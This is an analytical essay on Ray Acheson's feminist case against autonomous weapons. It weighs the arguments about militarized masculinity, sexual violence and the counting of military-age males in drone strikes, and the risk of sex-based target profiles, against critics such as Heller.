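# Ray Acheson's feminist case against autonomous weapons

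## Who Ray Acheson is and the ideas the argument starts from

Ray Acheson is a disarmament campaigner and writer who directs Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament program of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). Since 2014 Acheson has argued against autonomous weapons in papers, essays and submissions to the United Nations. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets from sensor data without a further human decision. Acheson shares the common objections about the laws of war and the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for a wrongful killing, and adds a feminist one.

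Acheson argues that many societies measure power by violence and manhood by readiness to use it, and that governments and companies develop weapons on those terms. An autonomous weapon would be the extreme case, because it would kill without the empathy or hesitation that sometimes stops a soldier. It would also have to recognize people by things a sensor can measure. Acheson says armed forces already count men of fighting age as combatants on thin evidence, so the software would turn sex, race and other markers into grounds for killing, whether through biased data or by design. Killing people because of their sex is gender-based violence, even when the victims are men, and it strengthens the same idea of manhood. Acheson concludes that states should prohibit these weapons, because rules about careful use cannot fix the problem when the weapon works by sorting people. Some of these steps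 don't depend on the others. For example, the objection to sorting people for death by sex would stand even if masculinity had nothing to do with why anyone builds the weapon.

### Role and writings

WILPF has opposed war since its founding in 1915. It was a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and five other organizations launched in October 2012, according to Hunt's *Campaigner's Kit* (2019). Reaching Critical Will sat on the coalition's steering committee "for many years", as Acheson wrote in *Stopping Autonomous Violence at the UN and Beyond* (2025). Reaching Critical Will's *Preventing the development of autonomous weapon systems* describes how the program's staff attend the UN meetings on autonomous weapons, publish daily reports from them and press delegates for a ban. Acheson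 therefore writes as a participant in the negotiations, mostly for diplomats and other campaigners, and takes much of the evidence from scholars and journalists.

The main texts, in order, are these:

- In *Sex and Drone Strikes* (2014), Acheson, Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash object to the reported American practice of treating maleness as a sign of militancy, and warn that autonomous targeting could inherit it.
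- "Gender and Bias", an essay for campaigners, appeared as a chapter of the kit that Erin Hunt of the organization Mines Action Canada prepared in March 2019, eleven months before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigner's Kit* (2020).
- Acheson's *A WILPF Guide to Killer Robots* (2020), whose third edition came out in January of that year, is an introduction to the weapons, the objections to them and the diplomacy.
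- *Autonomous Weapons and Patriarchy*, from October 2020, applies the ideas of patriarchy and militarized masculinity to weapons that target people by algorithm, as the publisher's notice, *New publications provide feminist perspectives on autonomous weapon systems* (2020), explains.
- *Autonomous Weapons and Gender-Based Violence*, its companion from the same month, covers sexual violence and the impunity that surrounds gendered violence.
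- The Center for War Studies' *Feminist and Queer Perspectives on the Violence of Weaponised Security* is an undated essay that Acheson wrote for the University of Southern Denmark, probably in 2022 or later, since the note on the author lists a book from that year.
- WILPF's *Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) puts the case briefly in the organization's own name.
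- In *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Acheson extends the case to military AI in general and calls for a ban on all of it.

Acheson also contributed the chapter "Gendered Perspectives" to *Humanitarian impact of drones* (2017), a report from Article 36, the British organization that co-published the 2014 paper. The 2024 submission names no author, and the introduction to WILPF's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) acknowledges that Taniel Yusef of WILPF's British section contributed to it. Its claims therefore belong to WILPF. The 2024 and 2025 submissions repeat whole passages of the 2020 guide nearly word for word, so agreement among these texts shows a settled position rather than several independent findings.

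### What the terms mean

People fly the armed drones discussed in the 2014 paper by remote control, choose their targets and decide when to fire, so these drones are not autonomous weapons. In the guide, Acheson contrasts drones with autonomous weapons, which would choose targets and fire by themselves once deployed. The guide also defines autonomous weapons more briefly as weapons that "operate without meaningful human control". This definition does not quite match the first description, which concerns what a machine does, because it depends on a judgment about how much human involvement is enough. In 2020, Acheson lists Israel's Iron Dome, which detects and destroys short-range rockets, among more than 380 "partly autonomous" systems that at least twelve countries had deployed or were developing. A rocket interceptor can fit the first description, but whether it fits the second depends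 on what supervision counts as meaningful.

Acheson has also opposed defining autonomous weapons so narrowly that the definition would cover nothing. *Affrontare i costruttori di guerra* (2023), the Italian translation of Acheson's editorial on that year's UN talks, responds to France's proposal to prohibit "fully" autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. France meant weapons that operate entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Acheson argues that no such weapon is likely to exist, because people always develop and deploy them. For Acheson, the present problem is that people are building machines that use sensors and software to select and strike targets without human judgment about the particular target.

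Acheson's argument therefore relies heavily on meaningful human control, which Machiko Kanetake, in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls one of the focal concepts of the international negotiations. Acheson defines it as control over a weapon's "critical functions", the selection and engagement of targets, including when, where and how people use the weapon, against what or whom, and with what effects. This definition leaves open how closely a person must control those functions. Noel Sharkey of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control addresses that question in a chapter of Hunt's kit. He observes that one or two people operating a swarm of weapons do exercise a form of human control, but he asks what kind of control would guarantee that someone weighs the significance of a target, the need to attack it and the likely accidental effects. By this standard,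 an operator who presses a button without the time or information to judge the attack lacks meaningful control.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires warring parties to distinguish civilians from combatants at all times and to direct attacks only against combatants. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the attacker to presume that they are.

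Acheson uses several social terms more broadly than everyday speech does. Gender, in the 2025 submission, means the "socially constructed roles, behaviours, and norms" that a society attributes to people as men, women, trans or nonbinary, and Acheson adds that it is "always a function of power relations". Patriarchy is the social order that divides gender into two and gives men supremacy. Acheson calls it "intersectional", meaning that it also ranks people by race, sexuality, religion, disability and more. A weapon that targeted an ethnic group would therefore count as patriarchal even if it did not select targets by sex. This broad definition lets Acheson treat racial and sexual profiling as one problem, but it also makes calling a given weapon patriarchal less informative.

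Militarized masculinity is the norm that equates manhood with readiness to fight, dominate and kill. The earlier texts use the terms "violent masculinity" or "violent masculinities", which Acheson, Moyes and Nash define as a social construction linking masculinity with preparedness to use military action and to wield weapons. In the guide, Acheson describes a standard that makes willingness to kill essential to being "a real man", but says that not all men accept it. A pacifist man or a woman who flies drones is therefore no counterexample, because the claim is about what armies and societies reward. Acheson likewise argues that the bias persists whatever an individual engineer's sex or race, because it dominates the surrounding culture. A fair test would examine institutions to see whether the people who commission and build these weapons prize them for the qualities the norm equates with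 manhood.

The 2014 paper defines gender-based violence as violence against a person based on that person's sex or gender. Acheson and colleagues say it falls disproportionately on women and girls, but men and boys can also be victims. Here Acheson draws on Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote in 2006 about recognizing such violence against civilian men and boys. On Acheson's account, the attacker need not be hostile toward men. An officer who treats an unknown man as a militant partly because he is a man is using sex as a proxy for militant status, and that is enough to make the violence gender-based. Someone who reserves the term for violence with a gendered motive will disagree. That disagreement would change what to call the killing, but it would not affect the objection that being male is poor evidence of being a combatant.

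### From nuclear to autonomous weapons

Acheson's account of weapons and masculinity builds on feminist studies of nuclear strategy. In the summer of 1984, the American scholar Carol Cohn attended a workshop taught by nuclear strategists, then spent about a year among such specialists as an observer. Cohn's article *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) described a professional language full of sexual imagery for missiles and bland abstractions for mass death. Cohn learned to speak this language and found almost no way to talk about human victims in it, because it was about the weapons and what would happen to the weapons.

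In a later essay, Cohn tells a story that shows how the gendering works. A physicist was modeling nuclear attacks with colleagues when a revised calculation lowered the immediate deaths from thirty-six million to thirty million. His colleagues were pleased. When he realized what they were saying, he objected aloud, and the room went silent. He told Cohn that he had felt like a woman. Nobody had answered his objection, and making it had marked him as the wrong kind of person for the conversation.

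Cohn, Sara Ruddick and Felicity Ruby later extended the point to policy. Acheson's Center for War Studies essay summarizes their argument that people code nuclear disarmament as feminine and associate it with weakness and irrationality, but celebrate acquiring nuclear weapons as strong and rational. Acheson also draws on Catherine Eschle and Claire Duncanson, who find two masculine roles in how governments talk about the bomb: the dominator who can inflict violence and the protector who can deter it. The idea was present in Acheson's circle by 2010, when Reaching Critical Will published a chapter by Cohn, Ruddick and Felicity Hill on gender and weapons of mass destruction. The 2014 drone paper quotes that chapter on a "feminized and devalued notion of peace".

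Acheson had also met the pattern as a campaigner. They have served on the steering group of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017, the year a majority of states without nuclear weapons adopted a treaty banning them. Acheson says officials of nuclear-armed states tried to "feminise" supporters of a ban by calling them emotional and irrational. The Lakenheath Alliance for Peace reproduces this passage in *Nuclear Weapons and Patriarchy*. In *Banning the bomb, smashing the patriarchy*, Acheson names the association of weapons with power as one of the main obstacles to disarmament, and calls that association gendered. This explains how an argument can be dismissed without a hearing, but it doesn't show that the argument was right. An official may dismiss disarmament as soft and still be correct that deterrence prevents wars, because that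 depends on how states behave. Acheson denies that deterrence prevents wars, but on other grounds.

To extend the analysis to autonomous weapons, Acheson uses a second idea, from scholars of technology such as Judy Wajcman and Cynthia Cockburn, that gender relations become "materialised in technology". On this view, machines carry the assumptions of the people and institutions that produce them. The essay for the Center for War Studies presents nuclear and autonomous weapons together as gendered technologies of violence, but they are gendered in different ways. A nuclear weapon projects power even when it is unused, so most of the analysis concerns what it symbolizes. Acheson calls autonomous weapons "categorisation machines", and the assumptions that matter are the ones in the software, which would decide who counts as a target. This claim about software goes well beyond anything Cohn had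 claimed. Cohn based her analysis on a year of listening to strategists, whereas Acheson reports no comparable fieldwork among weapons engineers in the essay and writes that "we can imagine" how such weapons would serve patriarchy.

The two debates are most alike in how they treat emotion. Supporters of the nuclear ban were told they were too emotional to be taken seriously. In the guide, Acheson reports that proponents of autonomous weapons see the lack of emotion as an advantage, since a robot will not rampage out of revenge or rape. Acheson answers that a machine without anger also lacks mercy, and that someone could program it to commit sexual violence. Both sides are predicting conduct in war, and Cohn's work on how strategists talk cannot show which of them is right.

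## How autonomous weapons are said to express militarized masculinity

### From the meaning of weapons to their design

Acheson argues that people treat weapons as symbols of power and associate this power with militarized masculinity. Technology takes on the norms of the society that makes it, so weapons from armed forces and companies with a strong culture of militarized masculinity will reflect it too.

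In the 2020 guide, Acheson uses history to support the claim that weapons are symbolic, arguing that people have built everything from small arms to atomic bombs to dominate others and that companies have profited from the sales. Domination can't be the whole explanation, since a state may buy a rocket interceptor simply because rockets are falling on its cities. But the argument only requires that weapons confer status as well as serve a practical purpose.

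Acheson explains the link to manhood most fully in "Gendered Perspectives", a chapter of *The Humanitarian Impact of Drones*, which Acheson, Bolton and colleagues (2017) edited. The chapter relies on sociological work about "hegemonic masculinity", the idealized image of a man against which a society ranks women and other men. In many cultures, Acheson says, this ideal man is heterosexual, aggressive, rational, physically tough and unemotional. Military training openly enforces the ideal. Instructors call recruits who fall behind "girls", and many armies insult a beaten enemy by calling him a woman. This is the best-supported part of the reasoning, because researchers can observe how people in an institution talk and who is rewarded. Acheson also grants that the norm varies between countries, and between combat and peacekeeping, which makes it harder to say which version of manhood a particular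 weapon would express.

The claim about technology rests partly on history. Wajcman (2010), in *Feminist theories of technology*, recounts how engineering became a white, male, middle-class profession in the late nineteenth century, and how "technology" came to mean machines rather than fabrics and other things associated with women. Cockburn and other socialist feminists of the 1980s traced women's exclusion from technology to men's control of the skilled trades during the Industrial Revolution, and concluded that masculinity was embedded in the machinery itself. This helps explain why Acheson thinks an individual engineer's gender makes little difference. A woman who joins a weapons program works to requirements the institution has already set, and Wajcman adds that technical industries expect women to adopt a masculine professional identity but expect no similar change from men.

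However, Wajcman presents Cockburn's view as an earlier, rather pessimistic stage of the field. Later scholars describe gender and technology as shaping each other, and Wajcman concludes that technology is "neither inherently patriarchal nor unambiguously liberating". In the essay for the Center for War Studies, Acheson also denies that technology is inherently masculine or feminine, but predicts that a weapon programmed in a patriarchal, racist society "will be inscribed with these biases". Wajcman's theory gives a reason to look for such biases, but someone would have to examine a particular weapon to establish whether it has them.

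In *Gendering a Warbot*, Heather Roff (2016) studied a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for robots that could carry out complex tasks in dangerous places. The competing teams chose to build humanoid robots, and Roff argues that they perpetuated a gendered narrative through the robots' design, names and assigned roles. But a team could rename a robot without changing what it does. Acheson's more serious worry is that gender norms in targeting software could affect who is killed.

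### Killing from a safe distance

In the 2017 chapter, Acheson raises the puzzle of how a norm that prizes courage could lead to a weapon that spares its user all danger. Acheson compares attacking someone who cannot respond to shooting a person in the back. The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, whom Acheson quotes, writes that by the traditional standards of bravery and sacrifice a drone "looks like the weapon of cowards". The political scientist Mary Manjikian cites a similar complaint from a Lebanese newspaper editor, who said that Israelis and Americans send machines because "they don't want to fight us like real men". According to Chamayou, American air force officers at first resisted drones partly because the aircraft threatened a sense of virility that depended on taking risks.

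Acheson argues that the ideal of militarized masculinity changes to fit the weapon. Manjikian describes magazine profiles of "geek warriors" who pose in military gear beside the weapons they pilot remotely. The profiles include statistics about their kills and present technical skill as a warrior's skill. Chamayou adds that self-preservation replaces self-sacrifice, and that courage comes to mean bearing the psychological harm of killing. During the First World War, Jane Addams, the founder of WILPF, spoke of soldiers' nightmares as part of the case against war. Chamayou thinks the trauma of drone crews now makes a one-sided form of killing look heroic instead.

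The ideal of detachment also persists. Acheson cites an analysis by Lindsay Murch, then a doctoral candidate, of interviews with drone pilots. One pilot recalled an unspoken agreement not to talk about their experiences. Another denied any emotional response and justified the killing by citing the rules of engagement. But a third reported emotional disturbance and was thinking of leaving because the job wasn't making him the hero he had wanted to be.

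Bayard de Volo (2016), in *Unmanned?*, asks whether drone warfare brings about "gender recalibrations". Acheson takes from this article the idea that a drone can project a "predatory masculinity" whatever its operator feels. Names such as Predator and Reaper fit that description, and a former American drone operator told *The Intercept* that one drone was nicknamed "Sky Raper". On this reading, a drone that crosses a border without consent humiliates the government that cannot stop it and the men who cannot protect their communities, which gives those men a reason to fight back to reclaim their role as protectors.

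The profiles, nicknames and interviews are evidence of how people talk about drones, although Acheson gives no figures for how many pilots share the reactions quoted. There is also evidence that the older ideal of courage persisted, at least among some veterans. In February 2013 the US defense secretary, Leon Panetta, announced a Distinguished Warfare Medal, which the press called a drone medal. An American veterans' organization complained that it would outrank the Purple Heart, the decoration for wounded troops, according to a Fox News report that Bayard de Volo cites.

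*Drone Disorientations* (2018) offers a rival reading, in which militarized masculinity makes killing in war morally intelligible by separating home from combat and distance from intimacy. Drone crews lose both distinctions, and the resulting anxiety remains unresolved. If so, drones unsettle the norm without putting a new version in its place. Acheson partly allows for this by saying that drones reinforce and undermine the norm at once. But this makes the theory hard to test, because it would fit both a dangerous weapon that demands courage and a safe one that redefines it. Comparing the promotions and honors of drone crews with those of fighter pilots would be a better test, because the result could contradict the theory.

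The 2020 guide says flatly that autonomous weapons will provoke "a violent masculine response" from the men under attack. This is the most speculative link in Acheson's argument. People in a bombed village may take up arms out of grief, political loyalty or a need for wages. Showing that threatened manhood motivates them would require interviews or recruitment records from places that drones have struck, and Acheson cites none.

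Moving from drones to autonomous weapons raises a further difficulty, because a drone has a pilot whose skill, composure or trauma can count as manly, while an autonomous weapon has nobody in that position when it attacks. The prestige might pass to programmers, commanders or the state. According to Manjikian, American military planners and technology developers use language that treats robots as subordinate and feminized, and they reserve hypermasculine imagery for soldiers with technological implants. This supports Acheson's general point that military institutions think about technology in gendered terms, but it fits badly with the picture of the weapon itself as a masculine predator.

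### Whether a machine's lack of emotion makes it more dangerous

In *To Preserve Our Humanity, We Must Ban Killer Robots* (2018), Acheson argues that a soldier may show mercy to someone they are permitted to kill, or refuse an order to massacre a village. A machine programmed to carry out the massacre, Acheson says, would do it without hesitation. Supporters of autonomous weapons, by contrast, welcome a machine that cannot panic or take revenge.

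In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, says that critics who make this argument imagine a soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and controls their anger. Decades of psychological research contradict this picture, and the dangers and uncertainties of combat make people's biases worse. Heller also argues that complying with the laws of war does not require compassion, that stress and anger do more harm in combat than compassion does good, and that compassion can itself lead to bad outcomes. Pity for a wounded friend, for instance, could make a soldier crueler to the other side.

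Heller also argues that people, not autonomous weapons, decide to kill, and that they do so earlier, when they program the targeting rules the weapon executes. He expects that better sensors and software will eventually let such weapons comply with the law more reliably than soldiers do. He takes more seriously the objection that weapons which reduce casualties make it easier for democracies to go to war, but he points out that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

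Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, who study the ethics of war and belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, reply in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) that critics don't need a romantic view of soldiers. Even a badly flawed person can understand what a violent death means, and the laws of war assume agents with that understanding. A machine that takes over a person's role in an attack lacks that understanding, however accurately it identifies targets.

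Schwarz and Renic also accuse Heller of comparing real people with imaginary machines. Their example of a real system is Project Maven, an American program that sifts large volumes of data to nominate targets. People still approve the targets, but they may have to approve as many as 80 in an hour, which Schwarz and Renic argue turns approval into a mechanical task. The example shows how software can weaken human judgment while a person nominally remains in charge. It is weaker evidence of how a weapon would behave with nobody approving its targets, and Heller's claim was about what such weapons will eventually do. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to compare the civilian harm that soldiers and autonomous weapons cause on similar missions.

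Their reply only partly helps Acheson. If the objection is that only someone who understands killing should do it, how soldiers behave on average matters little. But Acheson also predicts that empathy will restrain some soldiers, which is a claim about behavior. Heller's challenge to that claim holds unless there is evidence that mercy prevents more wrongful killing than fear and anger cause.

Acheson does not idealize soldiers, though. In the guide, they write that people can be violent and break laws, and that turning people into fighters tends to require breaking down their ethics and building up a masculinity "lacking in empathy". This creates a problem for their argument, because if training has already removed most of a soldier's empathy, replacing the soldier with a machine removes little more.

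Acheson calls autonomous weapons the "pinnacle" of this process, which suggests that training weakens restraint and the machine eliminates what is left. Murch's disturbed pilot suggests that some restraint does remain after training. But distress after an attack doesn't help the people it killed, even if it leads the pilot to quit before the next one. Acheson's evidence shows that some empathy survives training, but not how often it stops anyone from firing.

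The argument about refusal is less affected by this tension. In 2014 Human Rights Watch argued that even hardened troops can turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, and that a leader with autonomous weapons would no longer have to fear this. A ruler needs many people to carry out a massacre, so the possibility that some soldiers will refuse out of conscience may deter the order even if most would obey it.

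But a machine need not obey every instruction. The roboticists Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz have demonstrated a robot that rejects commands that don't meet conditions written into its software. A government could program legal limits into a weapon in the same way, but a government planning an atrocity would leave them out. The effect of such weapons therefore depends largely on whether soldiers commit crimes against their leaders' wishes or on their leaders' orders. Machines might reduce the first kind of crime but make criminal orders easier to carry out.

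### The claim that "robots don't rape"

The same distinction appears in an argument about sexual violence. In May 2014, at a UN meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, several supporters said a machine, unlike a soldier, would never commit rape. Charli Carpenter, the political scientist whose work on violence against civilian men Acheson uses, was there and wrote a rebuttal for the blog Duck of Minerva. Carpenter calls the claim a twist on the roboticist Ronald Arkin's broader argument that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers because they do not tire or lash out when a friend dies.

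Carpenter points out that the International Criminal Court's definition of rape includes forced penetration with any object, so a machine could carry it out. The more important objection is that supporters treat wartime rape as a lapse of discipline, although states have often ordered it. Carpenter's examples include the Japanese military's sexual enslavement of Korean women during the Second World War, and commanders in Bosnia who ordered soldiers to rape and threatened them with castration and death if they refused. Carpenter also cites the political scientist Dara Cohen's data on 86 major civil wars between 1980 and 2009. State forces reportedly committed rape in 67 of them, and 85 percent of those 67 conflicts included reports of rape in detention.

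Sandvik and Lohne made a similar case the following year in *What's Wrong with the Idea that 'Robots don't Rape'?* (2015), written for the Peace Research Institute Oslo. They stress that a robot, unlike a soldier, cannot refuse an illegal command to rape. They also argue that lobbyists and manufacturers who claim robots don't rape are exploiting the moral force of the campaign against wartime rape to win new markets, much as governments have used online child pornography to justify widespread censorship. In the guide, Acheson likewise argues that states and armed groups already order sexual violence, and that a machine would not hesitate to carry it out.

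These replies defeat the claim that a machine could never rape, but not the narrower claim that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce rape that nobody ordered. An armed robot sent out in place of a patrol would not assault anyone on impulse. Cohen's figures can't rule out such a reduction, because they count conflicts with reports of rape rather than individual rapes, and because a state's soldiers may still act without orders. Sandvik and Lohne cite research showing that armed groups use sexual violence strategically, but there may be other rapes that commanders merely tolerate or fail to prevent. One reader of Carpenter's post also doubted that any government would pay for a machine built to rape, given the international outrage it would cause and the number of soldiers already willing to rape.

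The narrower claim also has limits. Guards and interrogators commit rape in detention, and a weapon that finds and attacks targets would not replace them. Any reduction in sexual violence would have to come mainly from keeping troops away from civilians or from one another. Acheson's 2017 chapter cites an estimate that colleagues sexually assaulted 26,000 American service members in 2012. Acheson also notes that sexual violence increases during and after wars. If autonomous weapons made wars easier to start, as Heller fears, the additional wars could offset some or all of the reduction.

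## How men come to be counted as combatants, and what automation would add

### Where sex can enter a drone strike

Acheson's account of gendered violence also covers the killing of men whom attackers take for fighters partly because they are men. The 2014 paper *Sex and Drone Strikes* raises three concerns about American practice. Being male might be part of the pattern that marks someone as a target. It might affect how planners judge bystanders, because the death of a man they presume to be a militant no longer weighs against the attack as a civilian's would. It might also affect how officials classify the dead afterward.

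Evidence for one of these practices isn't evidence for the others, since an agency could choose its targets carefully and still miscount the people it killed. The law also separates the first two. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* distinguishes deciding that a target is legitimate from deciding that the expected harm to nearby civilians is not excessive.

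The first concern arises mainly with signature strikes, in which the attacker doesn't know who the people are and targets them because their behavior or traits fit a pattern. In a "personality strike", by contrast, the attacker has intelligence about a particular individual. Acheson, Moyes and Nash cite reports that most American drone strikes were signature strikes. Because the government had not disclosed which signatures it used, they could only raise the possibility that sex was one of them.

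The best-known evidence is a May 2012 *New York Times* report that the Obama administration was in practice counting every man of fighting age killed in a strike as a combatant, unless intelligence cleared him after his death. A week later, ProPublica noted that, according to the *Times*, this method had allowed the counterterrorism adviser John Brennan to claim in June 2011 that there had not been a single collateral death in nearly a year. Some intelligence officials disliked the method, and The Intercept (2014) recalls that one called it "guilt by association" and said it produced "deceptive" estimates.

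A presidential aide called the *Times* description a "wild oversimplification", but officials did not deny presuming that unknown men killed in a strike were militants. Another official told ProPublica anonymously that the report was "not wrong" about one kind of case. If the United States knew that people in a house were building explosives or plotting an attack, it assumed that all fighting-age males there were involved. The official reasoned that such groups are paranoid and admit only people they trust.

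That reasoning would apply equally to a woman in the house, yet the official mentioned only males, so even this narrower version seems to depend partly on sex. Cameron Munter, a former American ambassador to Pakistan, was less sure that presence proved involvement, and remarked that one man's combatant could be another man's "chump who went to a meeting".

### What the government later disclosed

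In May 2013 the White House published *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force*, which required "near certainty" that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. A footnote added that males of military age may be non-combatants and that the government did not consider every such male near a target a combatant. This denies that all of them were counted as combatants, but it is compatible with a presumption that covers most men in most strikes. It also leaves open whether sex could be part of a signature.

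The 2014 paper also notes that the policy applied only outside "areas of active hostilities", and that the administration had not made clear which areas those were. It adds that the footnote did not specify whether it concerned choosing targets or counting bodies.

The government partly answered the second question in July 2016, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) repeated the footnote in a document about casualties, *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016). The summary reported 473 strikes between January 2009 and the end of 2015, with 64 to 116 non-combatant deaths. This range included people if officials had an "insufficient basis" for judging them to be combatants. If officials followed that rule as written, they were no longer presuming unknown men guilty, at least in these figures.

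Outside organizations estimated between 200 and slightly more than 900 non-combatant deaths for the same period. The intelligence office attributed the gap to its access to secret information and to misinformation in local media. Action on Armed Violence (AOAV), a British research charity, attributes it largely to the category of military-age males. To judge between these explanations, an investigator would need the evidence on individual deaths, to see how much proof officials required before they called a man a combatant.

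The 2016 figures also did not cover Afghanistan, where there is separate evidence of the older presumption. In The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*, an intelligence source who had worked on such missions said the military labeled dead military-age males "enemy killed in action" unless evidence showed otherwise. Leaked documents from a campaign called Haymaker recorded 155 people under that label after five months of airstrikes, and only 19 hits on intended targets. Lawfare thought the leak confirmed the 2012 *Times* report. But it questioned The Intercept's implication that nine in ten of the dead were entirely unknown, since an intended target's companions might also have been fighters whom the Americans had good reason to suspect.

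Clearer evidence on bystanders emerged only in 2021, when the Biden administration reviewed the strike rules of Donald Trump's first term. The *Times*, quoted in Salon (2021), reported that the rules for some countries often kept the near-certainty standard for women and children but required only "reasonable certainty" that a strike would not kill civilian men. In posts collected in *Charlie Savage’s Twitter Archive* (2021), the *Times* reporter Charlie Savage explained that it is easier to establish from the air that no women or children are present than to tell whether an armed man is a terrorist or a farmer.

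This supports the second concern more directly than anything Acheson and colleagues had in 2014, though the practice is slightly different from the one they feared. The lower standard allows a greater risk of killing civilian men, but doesn't presume that men are militants. Trump loosened the strike rules again after returning to office, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, though that alone doesn't show that the exception for men came back.

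### What the death figures can and cannot show

Acheson and colleagues also cite figures from Naming the Dead, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's project to identify people killed by drones in Pakistan. By August 2014 it had named 701 people, of whom 579, or 83 percent, were male. In 2019, AOAV's *‘Military Age Males’ in US Drone Strikes* used a later version of the list, with 732 names, including 607 men, 3 women and 101 children. AOAV puts the male share at about 99.6 percent, but that figure leaves out the children. Men make up about 85 percent of the 711 men, women and children.

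Neither figure can show that sex was a criterion. Most fighters are men, so nearly all the dead would have been men even if every missile had hit a confirmed fighter. A signature based on carrying weapons or visiting a training camp would also select mostly men, even if sex were not part of it. The list may also not represent all the dead. It includes three women and 101 children, which could mean that reporters had more trouble learning women's names.

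A better test would compare how an attacker treats men and women who behave the same way. AOAV describes one relevant case, the killing in Yemen of Abu Ali al-Harithi, a suspect in the bombing of the American warship USS *Cole*. The CIA launched the strike after the women and children among his associates had left in a separate car. AOAV's account suggests that the women's presence had held back the strike. The presence of the remaining men did not, though they may all have been militants.

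### How the count confirms itself

Suppose a missile kills ten people: two known fighters, five unidentified men, two women and a child. If officials presume that the unidentified men are militants, they record seven militants and three civilians. If they instead extend the presumption of civilian status in Article 50 of the 1977 protocol to the count, they record two militants and eight civilians.

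Now suppose that the five men were farmers. Under the first rule, the record still shows seven militants, just as it would if all five were fighters, so it can't be used to check whether the presumption was right. But an official who reads that seven of the ten dead were militants may conclude that the method of selecting targets works, and more strikes on the same pattern will add more supposed successes. Acheson, Moyes and Nash call this a "self-reinforcing loop" and argue that the attacker should have to prove militancy, since the dead man can't prove innocence.

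The civilian presumption has a similar statistical weakness, because it produces a count of eight civilians even if all five men were fighters. It is a rule for deciding whom to spare when an attacker is unsure, and a poor substitute for an investigation afterward. An honest count of this strike would report three to eight civilian deaths and list five people as unknown. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology at Lancaster University, shows how large that unknown group can be. She cites the Bureau's data on 3,341 people killed in Pakistan from 2004 through 2015. Only 52 were known high-value targets, 724 were children or identified civilians, and the remaining 2,565 were labeled "other". People in that last group were not necessarily civilians, but the label gives no grounds for calling them militants.

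### When sex is a proxy

Acheson counts this practice as gender-based violence, whatever the attacker's motive, because attackers use sex as a proxy for militancy. One test is to imagine a woman in the same house who had behaved the same way. If the attacker would have treated her as a civilian, the man died partly because of his sex.

An attacker who knows that nearly all the fighters in an area are men would be discarding evidence by ignoring sex. Acheson, Moyes and Nash concede that men may be likelier than women to be militants, and even that most men in some area might be. But they argue on moral grounds that nobody controls their sex, so using it systematically strips part of society of protection from attack. They apply the same reasoning to conscription, arguing that a state forcing men into its army doesn't entitle an enemy to presume that any particular man is a soldier.

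The objection that people don't control their sex is too broad. Small children don't control their age, but an attacker is right to treat it as a reason to spare them. The objection works better as a rule against using an unchosen trait to remove someone's protection. Its defenders would still have to explain why sex can't count as weak evidence alongside stronger evidence, such as a rifle and a position at an ambush site.

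Acheson could make a stronger reply using arithmetic. Suppose a district has 10,000 adults, half of them men, and 200 fighters, all men. Learning that an adult there is male raises the chance that he is a fighter from 2 percent to 4 percent, which still leaves a 96 percent chance that he is a civilian. Being male is therefore some evidence of being a fighter, but far too little to justify killing him. A man in the bomb-maker's house would be much more likely to be a fighter, but mostly because of where he was.

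The paper replies that, legally, being male can't remove the doubt that triggers Article 50. This argument is persuasive against treating all unidentified men as militants. It is less decisive against using sex as one component of a signature, which Acheson and colleagues also reject, because Article 50 doesn't list the evidence an attacker may consider or specify how much doubt is too much. The United States has also never ratified the protocol. The objection is simpler outside armed conflict, where human rights law permits lethal force only when strictly necessary to save life, so a statistical likelihood of belonging to an armed group wouldn't justify a killing. The paper adds that selecting people by sex would be direct discrimination.

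### From signature strike to target profile

An autonomous weapon needs a target profile, a set of sensor readings that triggers its attack. The 2014 paper notes that some weapons already recognize objects by heat and shape or by radar signature. In the 2025 submission, Acheson expects profiles of people to include infrared emissions, shape or biometric data, and argues that the "cultural dispositions" behind signature strikes would pass into the code.

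Sensors, including a drone's camera, can detect only features that a designer believes militants share, not whether someone is a militant. A drone crew can still notice something that this pattern of features leaves out, such as a funeral, and hold fire. With an autonomous weapon, someone has to set the pattern beforehand, and the weapon then applies it wherever the readings match. The argument doesn't apply to a profile that covers only incoming rockets, which is why some proposals would ban only weapons that target people.

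A profile could depend on sex even if no one specified it. The records of the invented strike label all seven men as militants and neither of the women, although officials had evidence against only two of the men. Software trained on those records could learn to classify men as militants. Removing sex from the data might not help much, because height, gait and clothing could indicate it. Acheson cites the political scientist Ingvild Bode, who argues that bias can enter through data, grow during design and become entrenched through use. In this case the bias would start with the counting rule, before anyone built a weapon.

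Acheson's discussion of bias covers three faults that need different remedies. The first is misrecognition, when a system reads a shovel as a rifle or mistakes one person for another. Here Acheson relies partly on *Gender Shades*, the 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classified faces by sex. The software misclassified up to about a third of darker-skinned women, but fewer than one in a hundred lighter-skinned men. Those products are long out of date, and a follow-up audit that Acheson also cites found that the companies had soon narrowed the gap. The study shows that developers can sell biased software without noticing. Its error rates can't show how current systems perform, let alone how well a weapon would classify a blurred figure seen from the air.

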